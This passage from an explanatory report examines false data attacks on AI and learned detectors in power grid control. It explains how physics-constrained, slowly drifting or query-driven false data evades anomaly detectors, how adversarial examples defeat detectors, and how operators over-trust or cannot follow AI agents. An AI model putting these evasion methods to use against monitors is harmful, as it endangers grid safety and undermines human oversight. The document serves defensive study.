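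*Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, using a large pretrained forecaster to check sensor data. In a simulation with one sensor, an attacker who planned to evade only one of two detectors pushed the system's state off by 0.637 on average. When the attacker could query the second detector and had to evade both, the error fell to 0.007. The simulation covered only ten trials on a simple linear system, and the attacker could not see inside the second detector.

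### Repairing, discarding or replacing a suspicious reading

Once a reading looks suspicious, the control centre can repair it, leave it out, or replace it with a value from another source. Repair keeps whatever true information the reading still contains. For example, wavelets can separate slow trends from abrupt changes in a forecaster's inputs. Repair works best when the attack is small. If an intruder fully controls a meter, its readings may contain no true information to recover.

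Discarding the false reading avoids that problem, but the control centre must know which reading is false. In the three-bus grid, raising P12 from 0.3 to 0.6 set off bad data detection, but all three readings had residuals of the same size. Nothing in the data shows that P12 is false and that P23 = 0.2 and P13 = 0.5 are correct.

| Discarded reading | Value inferred from the other two | Apparent demand at bus 3 |
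|---|---|---|
| P12 (the false one) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P23 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| P13 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Only the first choice gives the true demand of 0.7 units. Even then, the two remaining readings always fit some pair of voltage angles, so the control centre can no longer detect another false reading. A larger grid with more meters would reduce both problems.

*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) develops methods that discard only the attacked sensor data. The defender does not need to know in advance how many sensors are under attack, and the attacked sensors can change at every time step. The study found no suitable measured data for a test, and it does not cover attacks on the training data.

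An alternative is to keep estimating the state of the whole grid while locating the bad readings. The method in *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) does this, and it reduced estimation error under false data injection by more than 70% in simulations of grids with 30 to more than 3,000 buses. On a 2,383-bus grid, each update took less than a minute on a laptop, which is fast enough for routine state estimation. The remaining error could still matter on a line close to its limit.

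Input cleaning can replace a suspect reading with an earlier reading, a forecast or a reading from a second instrument. The first two are always available, but they depend on nothing important having just changed, so they are least reliable during a real surge. A second instrument that uses a different communication route is better.

Whether to replace a suspect reading with an estimate depends on how the model uses the reading. A day-ahead forecaster can usually accept an estimate for one missing value. A control agent about to switch a line should not act on an estimate, and handing the decision to conventional automation or an operator may be safer. In either case, the control centre should keep the original reading for the anomaly detector and clearly mark any substitute.

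## How well do anomaly detectors catch attacks?

Learned detectors catch crude false data well, but they often miss attacks designed to look like normal operation. In one test on a simulated 300-bus grid, ten detectors missed 84% of such attacks on average. Because attacks are so rare, even a detector that catches 95% of them can raise more than 500 false alarms for each correct one.

### Learning from attacks or from normal operation

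A supervised detector learns from examples labelled as normal or attacked. It can pick up subtle signs of the attacks in its training data, but it may miss new kinds of attack. Other detectors learn only from normal operation and flag whatever does not fit. They might catch new kinds of attack, but they also flag harmless events absent from their training data.

Utilities have few recordings of real attacks, so researchers often create labelled examples by altering normal readings. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) describes three methods. The simplest makes small random changes to the readings. Another adds or subtracts up to a set fraction of each meter's usual range. The third, load redistribution, moves reported demand from some buses to others without changing the total. A detector trained on these examples learns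 to recognise these kinds of changes, but real attacks may differ from them.

### From normal readings to an alarm

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce normal data. Developers turn it into a detector as follows:

1. They collect readings from a period that they believe was free of attacks and put all the meters on a common scale.
2. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses each set of readings z into a few numbers. The other half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the full set from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the average rebuilding error, ‖z − ẑ‖², as small as possible, where ẑ is the rebuilt set.
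3. They run the trained network on normal readings that it has not seen and record the errors. If they accept false alarms in 1% of checks, they set the threshold at the value that only 1% of these errors exceed.
4. In operation, the detector raises an alarm whenever the error is above the threshold.

The compression forces the network to learn how normal readings vary together. Suppose that in the three-bus grid, demand at buses 2 and 3 always rises and falls in proportion. Normal readings are then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, all multiplied by the overall level of demand, so the encoder needs only that one number. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.061 gives false alarms in 1% of checks. The table shows the rebuilding error for a perfectly trained network, leaving out meter noise.

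| Situation | P12, P23, P13 | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand really rises by half | 0.45, 0.30, 0.75 | 0 | No |
| The coordinated attack on two readings | 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.25 | Yes |
| False data raises every reading by half | 0.45, 0.30, 0.75 | 0 | No |
| The customers at bus 2 really shut down | 0.23, 0.23, 0.47 | 0.066 | Yes |

The autoencoder catches the coordinated attack, which passed the residual test. But it raises a false alarm when the customers at bus 2 shut down, and it misses the attack that scales every reading. That attack produces exactly the same readings as a real rise in demand, so no detector that uses only these three readings could tell the two apart.

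The amount of compression also affects how well a detector catches attacks. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested principal component analysis, a simpler method that works like an autoencoder without the neural network. They fitted it to normal 27-number state estimates from a simulated 14-bus grid and kept the six strongest patterns. With three patterns or fewer, the method described normal operation too poorly and missed more of the slow attacks. With all 27, it could rebuild the attacks perfectly, so it no longer detected them.

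Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* that the scaling in step 1 can hide an attack, because rescaling each meter's readings separately can remove clues that come from the laws of physics. They designed false data that creates a large error in the voltage angles while barely changing the readings. On simulated grids with 14 to 118 buses, this attack evaded an autoencoder and several other learned detectors. Their method, which preserves the physical relationships during scaling, detected it better. The attack is a deliberate worst case, in which the attacker has many normal past readings.

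Attackers can also use autoencoders. In *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacker trains one on past power flows to learn what normal readings look like, then uses it to create false data.

### Ten detectors on a 300-bus grid

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* is the most demanding recent test of supervised detectors. The simulated grid has sensors at 87 of its 300 buses, and the attacker controls 10%, 30%, 60% or all of them. The attacker has past readings from those sensors but no map of the grid and no access to the detectors.

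The attacker first uses past readings to estimate how power flows change with voltages and angles. A neural network, the generator, then produces false readings. Training penalises the generator when its readings depart from the estimated relationships or when a second network can distinguish them from normal ones. The aim is false data that looks plausible both physically and statistically.

The researchers compared this attack with seven others, using ten detectors. They trained each detector on equal amounts of normal and attacked data and set its threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of normal hours. The table shows the share of attacked hours that three of the detectors missed, averaged over the four levels of access. The random forest combines many decision trees. The graph network uses the connections between buses as well as the readings. The physics-informed graph transformer uses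 both and also checks how well the readings fit the AC power-flow equations.

| Attack | Random forest | Graph network | Physics-informed graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling of readings | 83% | 90% | 3% |
| Errors based on each meter's usual range | 30% | 53% | 0% |
| Gradient attack on a substitute detector | 85% | 90% | 4% |
| Load redistribution | 1% | 12% | 0% |
| Physics-constrained false data | 94% | 87% | 74% |

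The physics check helped greatly against the simpler attacks, but even the best detector missed about three-quarters of the physics-constrained false data. On average, the ten detectors missed 84.28% of attacked hours. They flagged about 16% of those hours and 5.4% of normal ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence of this attack. The detectors were trained on examples of the attack, so unfamiliarity does not explain the low detection rate.

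Conventional bad data detection missed about 83% of the same attacks. The false data could still do harm. Ignoring their sign, the errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to about 4.1 gigawatts, or 22% of the grid's total demand. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, so the total was off by only about 15 megawatts and an operator watching it would have noticed little.

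An attacker who could query a detector might be even more successful. Hoque and colleagues tested an attacker who searched for physically consistent false data that a detector on the 14-bus grid would classify as normal. The detector caught only 26% of these attacks. Adding similar attacks to its training data raised this to 53% but slightly reduced its performance on ordinary data.

### What the test data leaves out

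The 300-bus study used a year of real hourly demand from PJM for the grid as a whole, but generated the demand at each bus from typical residential, commercial and industrial patterns. It tested about 1,150 hours in each of three runs, all on one grid layout.

It is unclear whether simulated data favours the detector or the attacker. Faulty meters, maintenance and changes in grid layout affect real readings, so a detector may raise more false alarms in use than in a simulation. A physics-informed detector may also perform better in simulation than on a real grid if the simulation uses the same equations and line data as the detector. But the attacker also learned from clean simulated readings, and might produce less convincing false data from a real utility's records. The 84% figure therefore shows a serious weakness in these detectors, but it can't be used to predict how often an attack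 on a real grid would succeed.

Better data is scarce. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) identified 83 datasets that researchers use to study attacks on industrial control systems. Only 15.7% came from systems in real operation, and many of those were recordings of household devices or other ordinary networks. 8.4% recorded an attack from the first intrusion into office computers to the disruption of equipment.

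**The way researchers divide the data can also inflate a score.** Grid readings change slowly, so neighbouring samples are often almost identical. If researchers shuffle the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, the detector may train on near-copies of the test samples. Hoque and colleagues measured this effect using a random forest on recordings of grid measurements and network traffic. The F1 score was 0.96 with shuffled data. It fell to 0.88 on average when the detector trained on earlier data and was tested on later data, and to 0.80 in a single test on the last quarter of each recording.

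A neural network that looked at five consecutive samples seemed the best with shuffled data, at 0.99, but scored 0.87 when the data was in time order. Even these lower scores may be too high, because each type of attack came from a separate recording session, and a detector could have learned to recognise the session instead of the attack. The two most important features were the number of network packets and their total size, which might depend on either the session or the attack.

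Hoque and colleagues also tested a detector on real traffic from a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a reported value. It missed most of these because it read only the message headers, which show who sent a message and when, and the false value was in the message itself. A more advanced model using the same headers would have the same problem.

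### More than 5,000 false alarms a year

Suppose a detector checks the grid once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and the grid is under attack for ten of those minutes. The detector catches 95% of attacked minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. The expected numbers of alarms are

true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 525,590 × 0.01 ≈ 5,256

Only 9.5 of about 5,265 alarms are real, or one in 554. Operators get more than 14 false alarms a day and may start to ignore them. The traffic detector tested by Hoque and colleagues would have produced about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

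This is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's error rates without considering how rare attacks are. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

The usual scores conceal the problem when half of the test data comes from attacks. The share of alarms that are real is called precision, which *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, defines as

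precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

The F1 score combines precision with the share of attacks caught. The table shows the same detector's results on a balanced test set and on the year described above.

| Score | Half of the minutes attacked | Ten minutes attacked in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.0% | 0.18% |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 96.9% | 0.36% |

The detector is unchanged, but its F1 score falls from 96.9% to 0.36% because normal minutes now vastly outnumber attacked ones. Its accuracy rises, which makes accuracy a particularly poor measure of performance. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate over the year.

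For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 55,000 normal minutes, or once every 38 days on average. Measuring such a low rate takes a long time, and tests with a few hundred or a few thousand samples cannot show that a detector meets this standard.

A control centre could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every two years, and a ten-minute attack would still be very likely to trigger an alarm. In practice, false alarms cluster because the unusual weather or maintenance work that causes one is usually still going on a minute later. Missed attacks cluster too, since false data that looks normal in one minute will probably look normal in the next.

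Kampourakis and colleagues recommend that researchers report false alarms per unit of time, the delay before detection and the number of alarms per attack. A utility could judge how much work a detector would create much better from these figures than from an F1 score.

### The ten detectors of 2017

Researchers who study images have found that a detector can do very well against a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to evade. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and found ways around all of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only with simple images.

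One detector caught 98.5% of manipulated pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to fool the detector as well, the attack succeeded every time and altered the pictures only about 10% more. An attacker who had to train a substitute detector on different pictures still succeeded 98% of the time.

Another method detected attacks on pictures of digits because the edges of the pictures were almost always blank and the attacks left faint marks there. The method found no such difference in colour photographs. Detectors trained on grid attacks from separate recording sessions could also rely on incidental features of their data.

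Carlini and Wagner's first attack on one detector, which checked for unstable answers when parts of the network were randomly switched off, left 60% of the manipulated images detectable. They had to reformulate the attack to defeat the detector. One failed adaptive attack is therefore only limited evidence that a detector is secure.

### Tramèr's test for detection claims

Tramèr gave a mathematical reason to doubt very high detection scores in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Suppose a model labels the grid's condition as safe or overloaded, and can also reject readings that look manipulated. The model is a robust detector at distance ε if it labels the true readings correctly and, for any altered readings within ε of them, either gives the correct label or rejects them.

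Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects readings and gives correct labels for changes of up to ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. An attacker changes the true readings x by at most ε/2, which gives x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. The label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for readings that the detector accepts. At least one set exists, because the true readings x are that close.
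3. Any accepted readings x′ are at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for them is also correct.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for a large neural network, so the classifier is impractical. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. A claim to detect attacks at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify them correctly at ε/2.

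Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors for images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. The main reason for these results was that most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not ones adapted to the detector.

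**The proof does not apply to every attack on a grid.** It requires a measure of distance in which two changes of ε/2 add up to no more than ε. Step 3 fails if the attacker can instead alter all the readings from any one substation, because two such changes could affect two substations. A detector that withstands tampering at any single substation therefore does not necessarily yield a classifier that withstands it too.

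The proof also assumes a working detector, which cannot exist for some false data. If an attacker raises all three readings in the small grid by half, they are identical to the readings from a real rise in demand. The control centre would need other information, such as a reading from a separate meter, to notice the attack.

The test is also harder to apply to grids because there is no equally well-established record to compare a new detector with. Tramèr could compare the claims with years of results for robust image classifiers on standard datasets, whereas grid studies differ in their simulated systems, attacks and limits on the false data.

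### When normal operation changes

A detector trained on last year's readings may flag this year's ordinary changes as attacks, a problem known as drift. Suppose customers at bus 2 in the three-bus grid install solar panels. On sunny days the bus supplies 0.1 units instead of drawing 0.1, while bus 3 still draws 0.7. The readings become about 0.17, 0.27 and 0.43, and the autoencoder's error rises to 0.13, more than twice its threshold, so it would raise an alarm almost every minute while the sun was shining.

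New factories, electric cars and changes in how operators run power plants can have similar effects. Li, Xiao and colleagues add that AI used for forecasting and dispatch may shift the grid's operating conditions, which could let small attacks pass as normal fluctuations.

Researchers have rarely tested detectors under these conditions. None of the 18 reviews that Kampourakis and colleagues examined reported a test on a continuous stream of data. In the recordings used by Hoque and colleagues, scores generally fell as the test data came from later times. This suggests that drift can affect detection quickly, but each recording lasted only minutes, too short to show how scores change between winter and summer.

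Continually updating the detector with recent readings can remedy this, but it also lets an attacker introduce false data so slowly that the detector learns to accept it. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests for detecting false data that gradually changed one voltage angle. The trend test predicts the next angle from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors. The pattern test uses principal component analysis to measure how far the estimated state is from patterns learned during normal operation. The table shows the share of 50 simulated attacks that each test detected.

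| Change per step | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test adjusted to the slowest attacks and missed most of them. The pattern test did much better because it compared each state with a fixed description of normal operation, so gradual changes did not shift its baseline. On the larger grid, it still missed about half of the slowest attacks.

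These attacks changed a single angle, which normal variation in demand rarely does. An attacker who coordinated changes at several buses to follow the usual patterns would be harder to catch, and the physics-constrained attack on the 300-bus grid was a similar attempt. The fixed patterns would also go out of date as the grid changed. If a utility refitted them using readings that already contained a slow attack, the pattern test could then accept the false data as normal. Checking the new training data against meters that use a separate communication route would reduce that risk.

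## What can human operators catch?

Operators can catch a manipulated model if they have practice, a few minutes, some information that the attacker has not touched, and a working way to overrule the software. In August 2003, operators in Ohio had enough time but did not know that their alarms had failed. In December 2015, operators in Ukraine saw an attack unfold on their screens but could not stop it. No published grid experiment appears to have measured how often operators accept advice from a manipulated model, but in flight simulators, people often accepted wrong advice from a computer.

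### Approving each action or supervising a machine

Some systems act only after an operator approves each action, while others act by themselves, so the operator supervising them has to notice their mistakes and step in.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* describes how a dispatcher could approve an AI model's remedies for congested lines. The dispatcher reviews the grid every five minutes, and the model recommends a remedy with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for a different remedy. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, already has a tool that leaves every decision to the operator, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

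Requiring an operator to approve the model's actions is safer if the model has been manipulated, because both the model and the operator must make a mistake before harm follows. But approval only works for decisions that can wait, since an overloaded line may trip before the operator responds.

| Decision | Time available | Operator's role | Possible check outside SCADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Milliseconds | Review afterwards | None in time |
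| Holding the frequency steady | Seconds to a few minutes | Supervise, switch to manual | A separate frequency meter |
| Relieving the most dangerous overloads | 15 minutes | Approve or replace a recommendation | A call to staff already at the substation |
| Scheduling power plants for tomorrow | Hours | Question the forecast | A second weather service |

Operators may have the most time to check a forecast when a false one is hardest to spot. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT's operators to think aloud as they worked. Time pressure rose as the moment for action approached, while uncertainty about the forecast fell. A day ahead, operators have hours to question a false forecast, but genuine forecasts also differ from each other. A few minutes ahead, a false value should stand out more, but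 few operators have time to investigate it.

### How operators judge what they see

Anderson and colleagues explain that operators in the United States generally come from line crews, substation crews or naval power plants. They recognise a situation from its resemblance to earlier ones, recall an action that worked then, and imagine its effect. If the effect looks wrong, they consider another. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision-making.

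Operators also apply simple rules as they scan their displays. They check, for example, whether a line that carries no power has an open breaker, and whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line that appears to carry 58 megawatts although the breakers at its ends appear open, so at least one of the readings must be wrong.

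Operators who apply such rules are doing bad data detection in their heads, and a careful attacker can satisfy both the rules and the software. Local knowledge is harder to get around. In the three-bus grid, an operator who knows that bus 2 serves only houses might wonder why it appears to be supplying power. If the attacker makes it appear to draw nothing instead, the operator might wonder why no customers have phoned about a power cut.

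Anderson and colleagues add that experienced operators can usually predict the direction of an action's effect, but may find its size very hard to estimate when the grid is in an unusual state. For example, they know that switching in a capacitor raises the local voltage, so they would probably reject advice to use one to lower it. They might, however, accept advice based on a line flow figure that is 20% too low.

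Operators usually test a decision in simulation software before carrying it out, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020). This can expose a bad recommendation if the readings are correct, but if the simulation starts from the same false readings as the model, it may confirm the model's mistake. Operators can avoid this problem by calling the substation to check the readings.

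### August 2003: nearly two hours without alarms

The official investigation of the 2003 blackout reconstructed what happened at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where it began.

| Time on 14 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working, and the operators do not notice |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that tripped and reconnected |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and trips |
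| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more high-voltage lines trip |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer support staff that something is seriously wrong |
| 16:06 | Another major line trips, and the failure starts to spread across the region |

The main problem was recognising the failure, rather than a lack of time. The operators worked without alarms for almost 90 minutes before they realised it, and the first of the three lines tripped an hour before the wider collapse. Other companies were phoning them with independent information. But a failed alarm system looks the same as a calm grid, and at first the calls did not persuade the operators that their own screens were wrong.

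The operators also had the authority to act. The investigators concluded that, near the end, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the collapse, but few operators would black out part of a city when their displays show nothing unusual.

The cause was a software fault, but an intruder who suppressed alarms could create the same situation. A simple precaution is to send a test signal every minute or so, with a separate warning if it fails to arrive. This would reveal an alarm system that had stopped working, but not one that an attacker had altered to suppress only certain alarms.

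### December 2015: operators who saw the attack

On 23 December 2015, attackers used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that an operator at one of them saw the cursor move by itself and open a substation's breakers. The operator tried to take back control, but the attackers ended the session and had already changed the password.

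About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control centres could not close the breakers remotely. They flooded a customer phone line with bogus calls too. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours.

The operators detected this attack easily because the attackers made no effort to hide the cursor. They had the authority to intervene but no working controls. An override button on the same computer network as the model would have the same weakness. The crews succeeded because they could operate the equipment without the network and the companies still had people who knew how.

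### Trials of AI advice in grid control rooms

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a transmission control room. The tool suggests ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours. It shows operators several options with evidence for and against each, which is meant to discourage them from simply accepting or rejecting the machine's choice.

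All eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators, worked through 11 small tasks, and nobody failed any. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Their average score was 90 out of 100 for performance and 69 for trust, which Viebahn and colleagues call moderate.

Three operators then used the tool freely and closely followed the 20 steps that the designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the last two. In those steps, they would have opened a substation drawing and read the exact switching actions. The shortcut was reasonable because they already knew these actions, but if an attacker had altered a familiar-looking plan, the skipped steps would have been the most likely to reveal it.

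The test included no poor advice or stressful situations, so it shows that operators can use the tool, but not that they would notice if someone had caused it to give bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing this in future.

Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested an early prototype that used a neural network to recommend how to prevent the overloads that would follow the loss of a line or generator. The only participant, a research engineer with control room experience, worked through six scenarios both with and without the tool in a realistic control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

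The participant often ignored the recommendations and was slightly faster without them, although the difference was not statistically significant. In five of the six scenarios, the participant trusted the tool less than the written procedures, partly because it identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and because its advice often differed from normal practice. Heart rate measurements suggested that using the tool took slightly more mental effort.

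One person's behaviour is weak evidence about operators in general. This participant's distrust might have protected the grid from manipulated advice, but people get no benefit from a tool they ignore.

Each scenario in the trial took about ten minutes, including carrying out the changes. Contingency analysis usually runs every five minutes, so a new overload can be almost five minutes old when operators first see it. Together these can take about 15 minutes, the limit for the most dangerous overloads, which leaves no time to phone a substation and check the readings.

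*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes another control room experiment, in which participants who trusted the AI more tended to react faster and have a lower pulse. Many also rated the AI as extra work. These are correlations, so trust may not have caused the faster reactions. If it did, it would save time when the AI's advice was right but might lead operators to act sooner on wrong advice.

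### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other available information. People may follow a wrong instruction, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The operators in Ohio missed the early line failures partly because their computer system did not flag them.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer didn't mention an event, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

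Experience may not stop operators from trusting an automated warning over conflicting evidence. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and others, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. This may be a sensible precaution when another engine is running, but the pilots did not use the contrary evidence in front of them.

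These rates do not transfer directly to power grids. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that many experiments use lay people and online workers, who may behave differently from experts. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), for example, participants needed no experience of mission planning and could start the test after getting five of six practice rounds right. Grid operators have years of training and, as Anderson and colleagues note, tend to distrust new technology.

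Operators' distrust of the tool's recommendations could fade. Suppose the tool makes a recommendation every five minutes and an attacker manipulates one in 10,000. Operators would see a manipulated recommendation about once every 35 days, and few people can stay suspicious for that long. An operator who checked every recommendation thoroughly would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

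Operators can also be too suspicious. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) distinguish misuse (relying on a machine when it is wrong) from disuse (rejecting it when it is right). A good experiment would measure both by giving operators a mixture of sound and manipulated advice. It could also use the methodology's penalty score, which adds up how far each piece of equipment is outside its limits. Accepting slightly wrong advice would then be penalised less than accepting advice that overloads a major line.

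AI4REALNET, a European project, has prepared much of what such an experiment needs. According to CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the project's test plan includes 12 scenarios, 62 performance measures, software that simulates cyberattacks, and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload.

### Falsified readings in simulators

The most relevant experiment on false displays comes from nuclear power. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, put two licensed operators in a full-scale control room simulator for three days. In the scenarios they analysed, valves opened or stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The displays were accurate in two of these scenarios, while in the other four some indicators falsely showed normal conditions.

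The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario, but automatic safety systems also acted, so this was not due to the operators alone. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit their own control actions, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. They did not stop to investigate, explaining that their job was to follow the procedures and make the plant safe before diagnosing the cause.

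This pilot study cannot provide a detection rate because it tested only one crew, which was smaller than normal. The operators also completed the accurate scenarios first, while still getting used to the simulator, and changed their strategy partway through.

The result is also less reassuring for a power grid. A reactor's procedures lead towards a safe shutdown, which is a good response to many problems, including undiagnosed ones. A grid has no equivalent, since switching it off is the harm operators are trying to prevent. If false readings show an overload on the wrong line, following the overload procedure correctly could make matters worse.

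No study seems to have reported what share of false readings power grid operators catch, with or without training on such data. The investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended better training in recognising bad data. By 2006, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and a software company had created simulator scenarios with misleading readings, which were not standard in the industry at the time.

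### An agent that people could not follow

A control agent may also choose actions that are too complicated for an operator to judge. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses a competition with more than 300 participants, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 in the same series as the one the KAIST-agent had won. In one part of the contest, agents ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines.

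A team from the Chinese company Baidu won with 59 points, on a scale where doing nothing scored 0 and completing every week would have scored 80. A program based on expert rules scored about 25. Nine of the 24 weeks were not completed by anyone.

The winning agent's best performance came on a simulated December morning. At 6 a.m., the opponent cut a very high-voltage line that supplied a large area, and the power shifted to smaller lines with little spare capacity. Demand kept rising until 10 a.m. The agent took 20 actions across seven substations in those four hours, sometimes combining three to five in sequence. No other agent survived this attack. Marot and colleagues consider sequences of more than three combined actions hard for operators to study, and call some of the agent's moves superhuman.

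Soon afterwards, the opponent attacked again and the grid failed. Marot and colleagues judged that "a human could most probably have solved" this attack, though they did not test that with a human operator. The contrast is still a reason not to assume that an agent that handles a very hard problem can also handle an easier one.

People struggle to check such plans because there are too many alternatives for an operator to compare. The teams reduced more than 70,000 possible switching actions to 1,000 at most, but even 1,000 actions allow a billion possible sequences of three actions and a million billion sequences of five.

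The operator can still simulate the one sequence that the agent proposes. If the readings are accurate, this would show whether the plan overloads a line. The ten best agents in each part of the competition also used simulation before acting. Their readings were always accurate because the opponent cut lines but did not falsify data.

Most plans were much simpler. More than 70% of the sequences used by the three best agents consisted of a single change at one substation, which a person could review. A utility could let operators approve these and refuse longer sequences, but on that December morning this rule would have blocked the moves that kept the grid running.

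An operator would also find it difficult to take over from the agent halfway through, with seven substations already rearranged and perhaps only minutes to understand why. Marot and colleagues conclude that AI is better suited to assisting the operator than to running the grid alone.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive too many alarms start to miss or ignore important ones. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators in Texas normally see about 1,000 alarms a day, and that the number may have exceeded 100,000 a day, or more than one a second, during the winter storm of February 2021.

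At 30 seconds per alarm, operators staffing one desk around the clock could handle 2,880 alarms a day. Handling 100,000 a day would take 35 such desks. In practice, operators have to skip most of them and hope to pick out the ones that matter.

The detector in the earlier calculation, with its 14 false alarms a day, would add little to the total. But investigating them at ten minutes each would take two hours and 20 minutes of somebody's day, almost always without finding anything. Nobody would have that time during a storm, which makes a storm a good moment for an attack.

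One remedy is to group related alarms, since a single broken line can set off dozens. Choi and colleagues say that utilities have asked software suppliers to solve this problem for more than a decade, without much progress. They propose using generative AI to connect alarms with their likely cause and suggest a response. This could help greatly in a storm, but it would also give attackers another model to target. If false data caused the software to treat an important alarm as a side effect of something harmless, the operator might never see it. The risk would be smaller if operators could still view the original alarms and the software could never hide the most serious ones.

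### Losing manual skill

Operators who leave routine work to software get less practice doing it themselves. They then have to take over when the software fails, often when the grid is in its most unusual state. CIGRÉ warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. CISA and its partners raise a similar concern about skills in their guidance. There is little direct evidence of how quickly grid operators lose these skills, partly because so few control rooms use AI for live decisions.

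Regular exercises can help operators learn to catch attacks. *PowerRange* (Bader, Wagner and Serror, 2026) presents a training simulator that combines a power grid with its computer networks, control room software and telephones. Trainers can use real attack methods without endangering equipment. Managers, control room staff and computer specialists train together because each group sees only part of an attack.

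Two pilot sessions suggested that the training improves cooperation and the response to incidents. Cooperation matters because the operators in Ohio and their computer support staff each knew things that the other group needed. The simulator calculates only the settled state of the grid after each change, so it cannot teach people about events that last a fraction of a second, but operators could not intervene in those anyway.

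### Explanations help operators and attackers

An explanation tool shows which inputs had the most influence on a model's output. In the earlier example, an attacker altered two demand readings by 0.05 each and pushed a simple forecast from 1.0 to 1.10. An explanation would divide that increase as follows:

latest reading: 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075

previous reading: −0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.025

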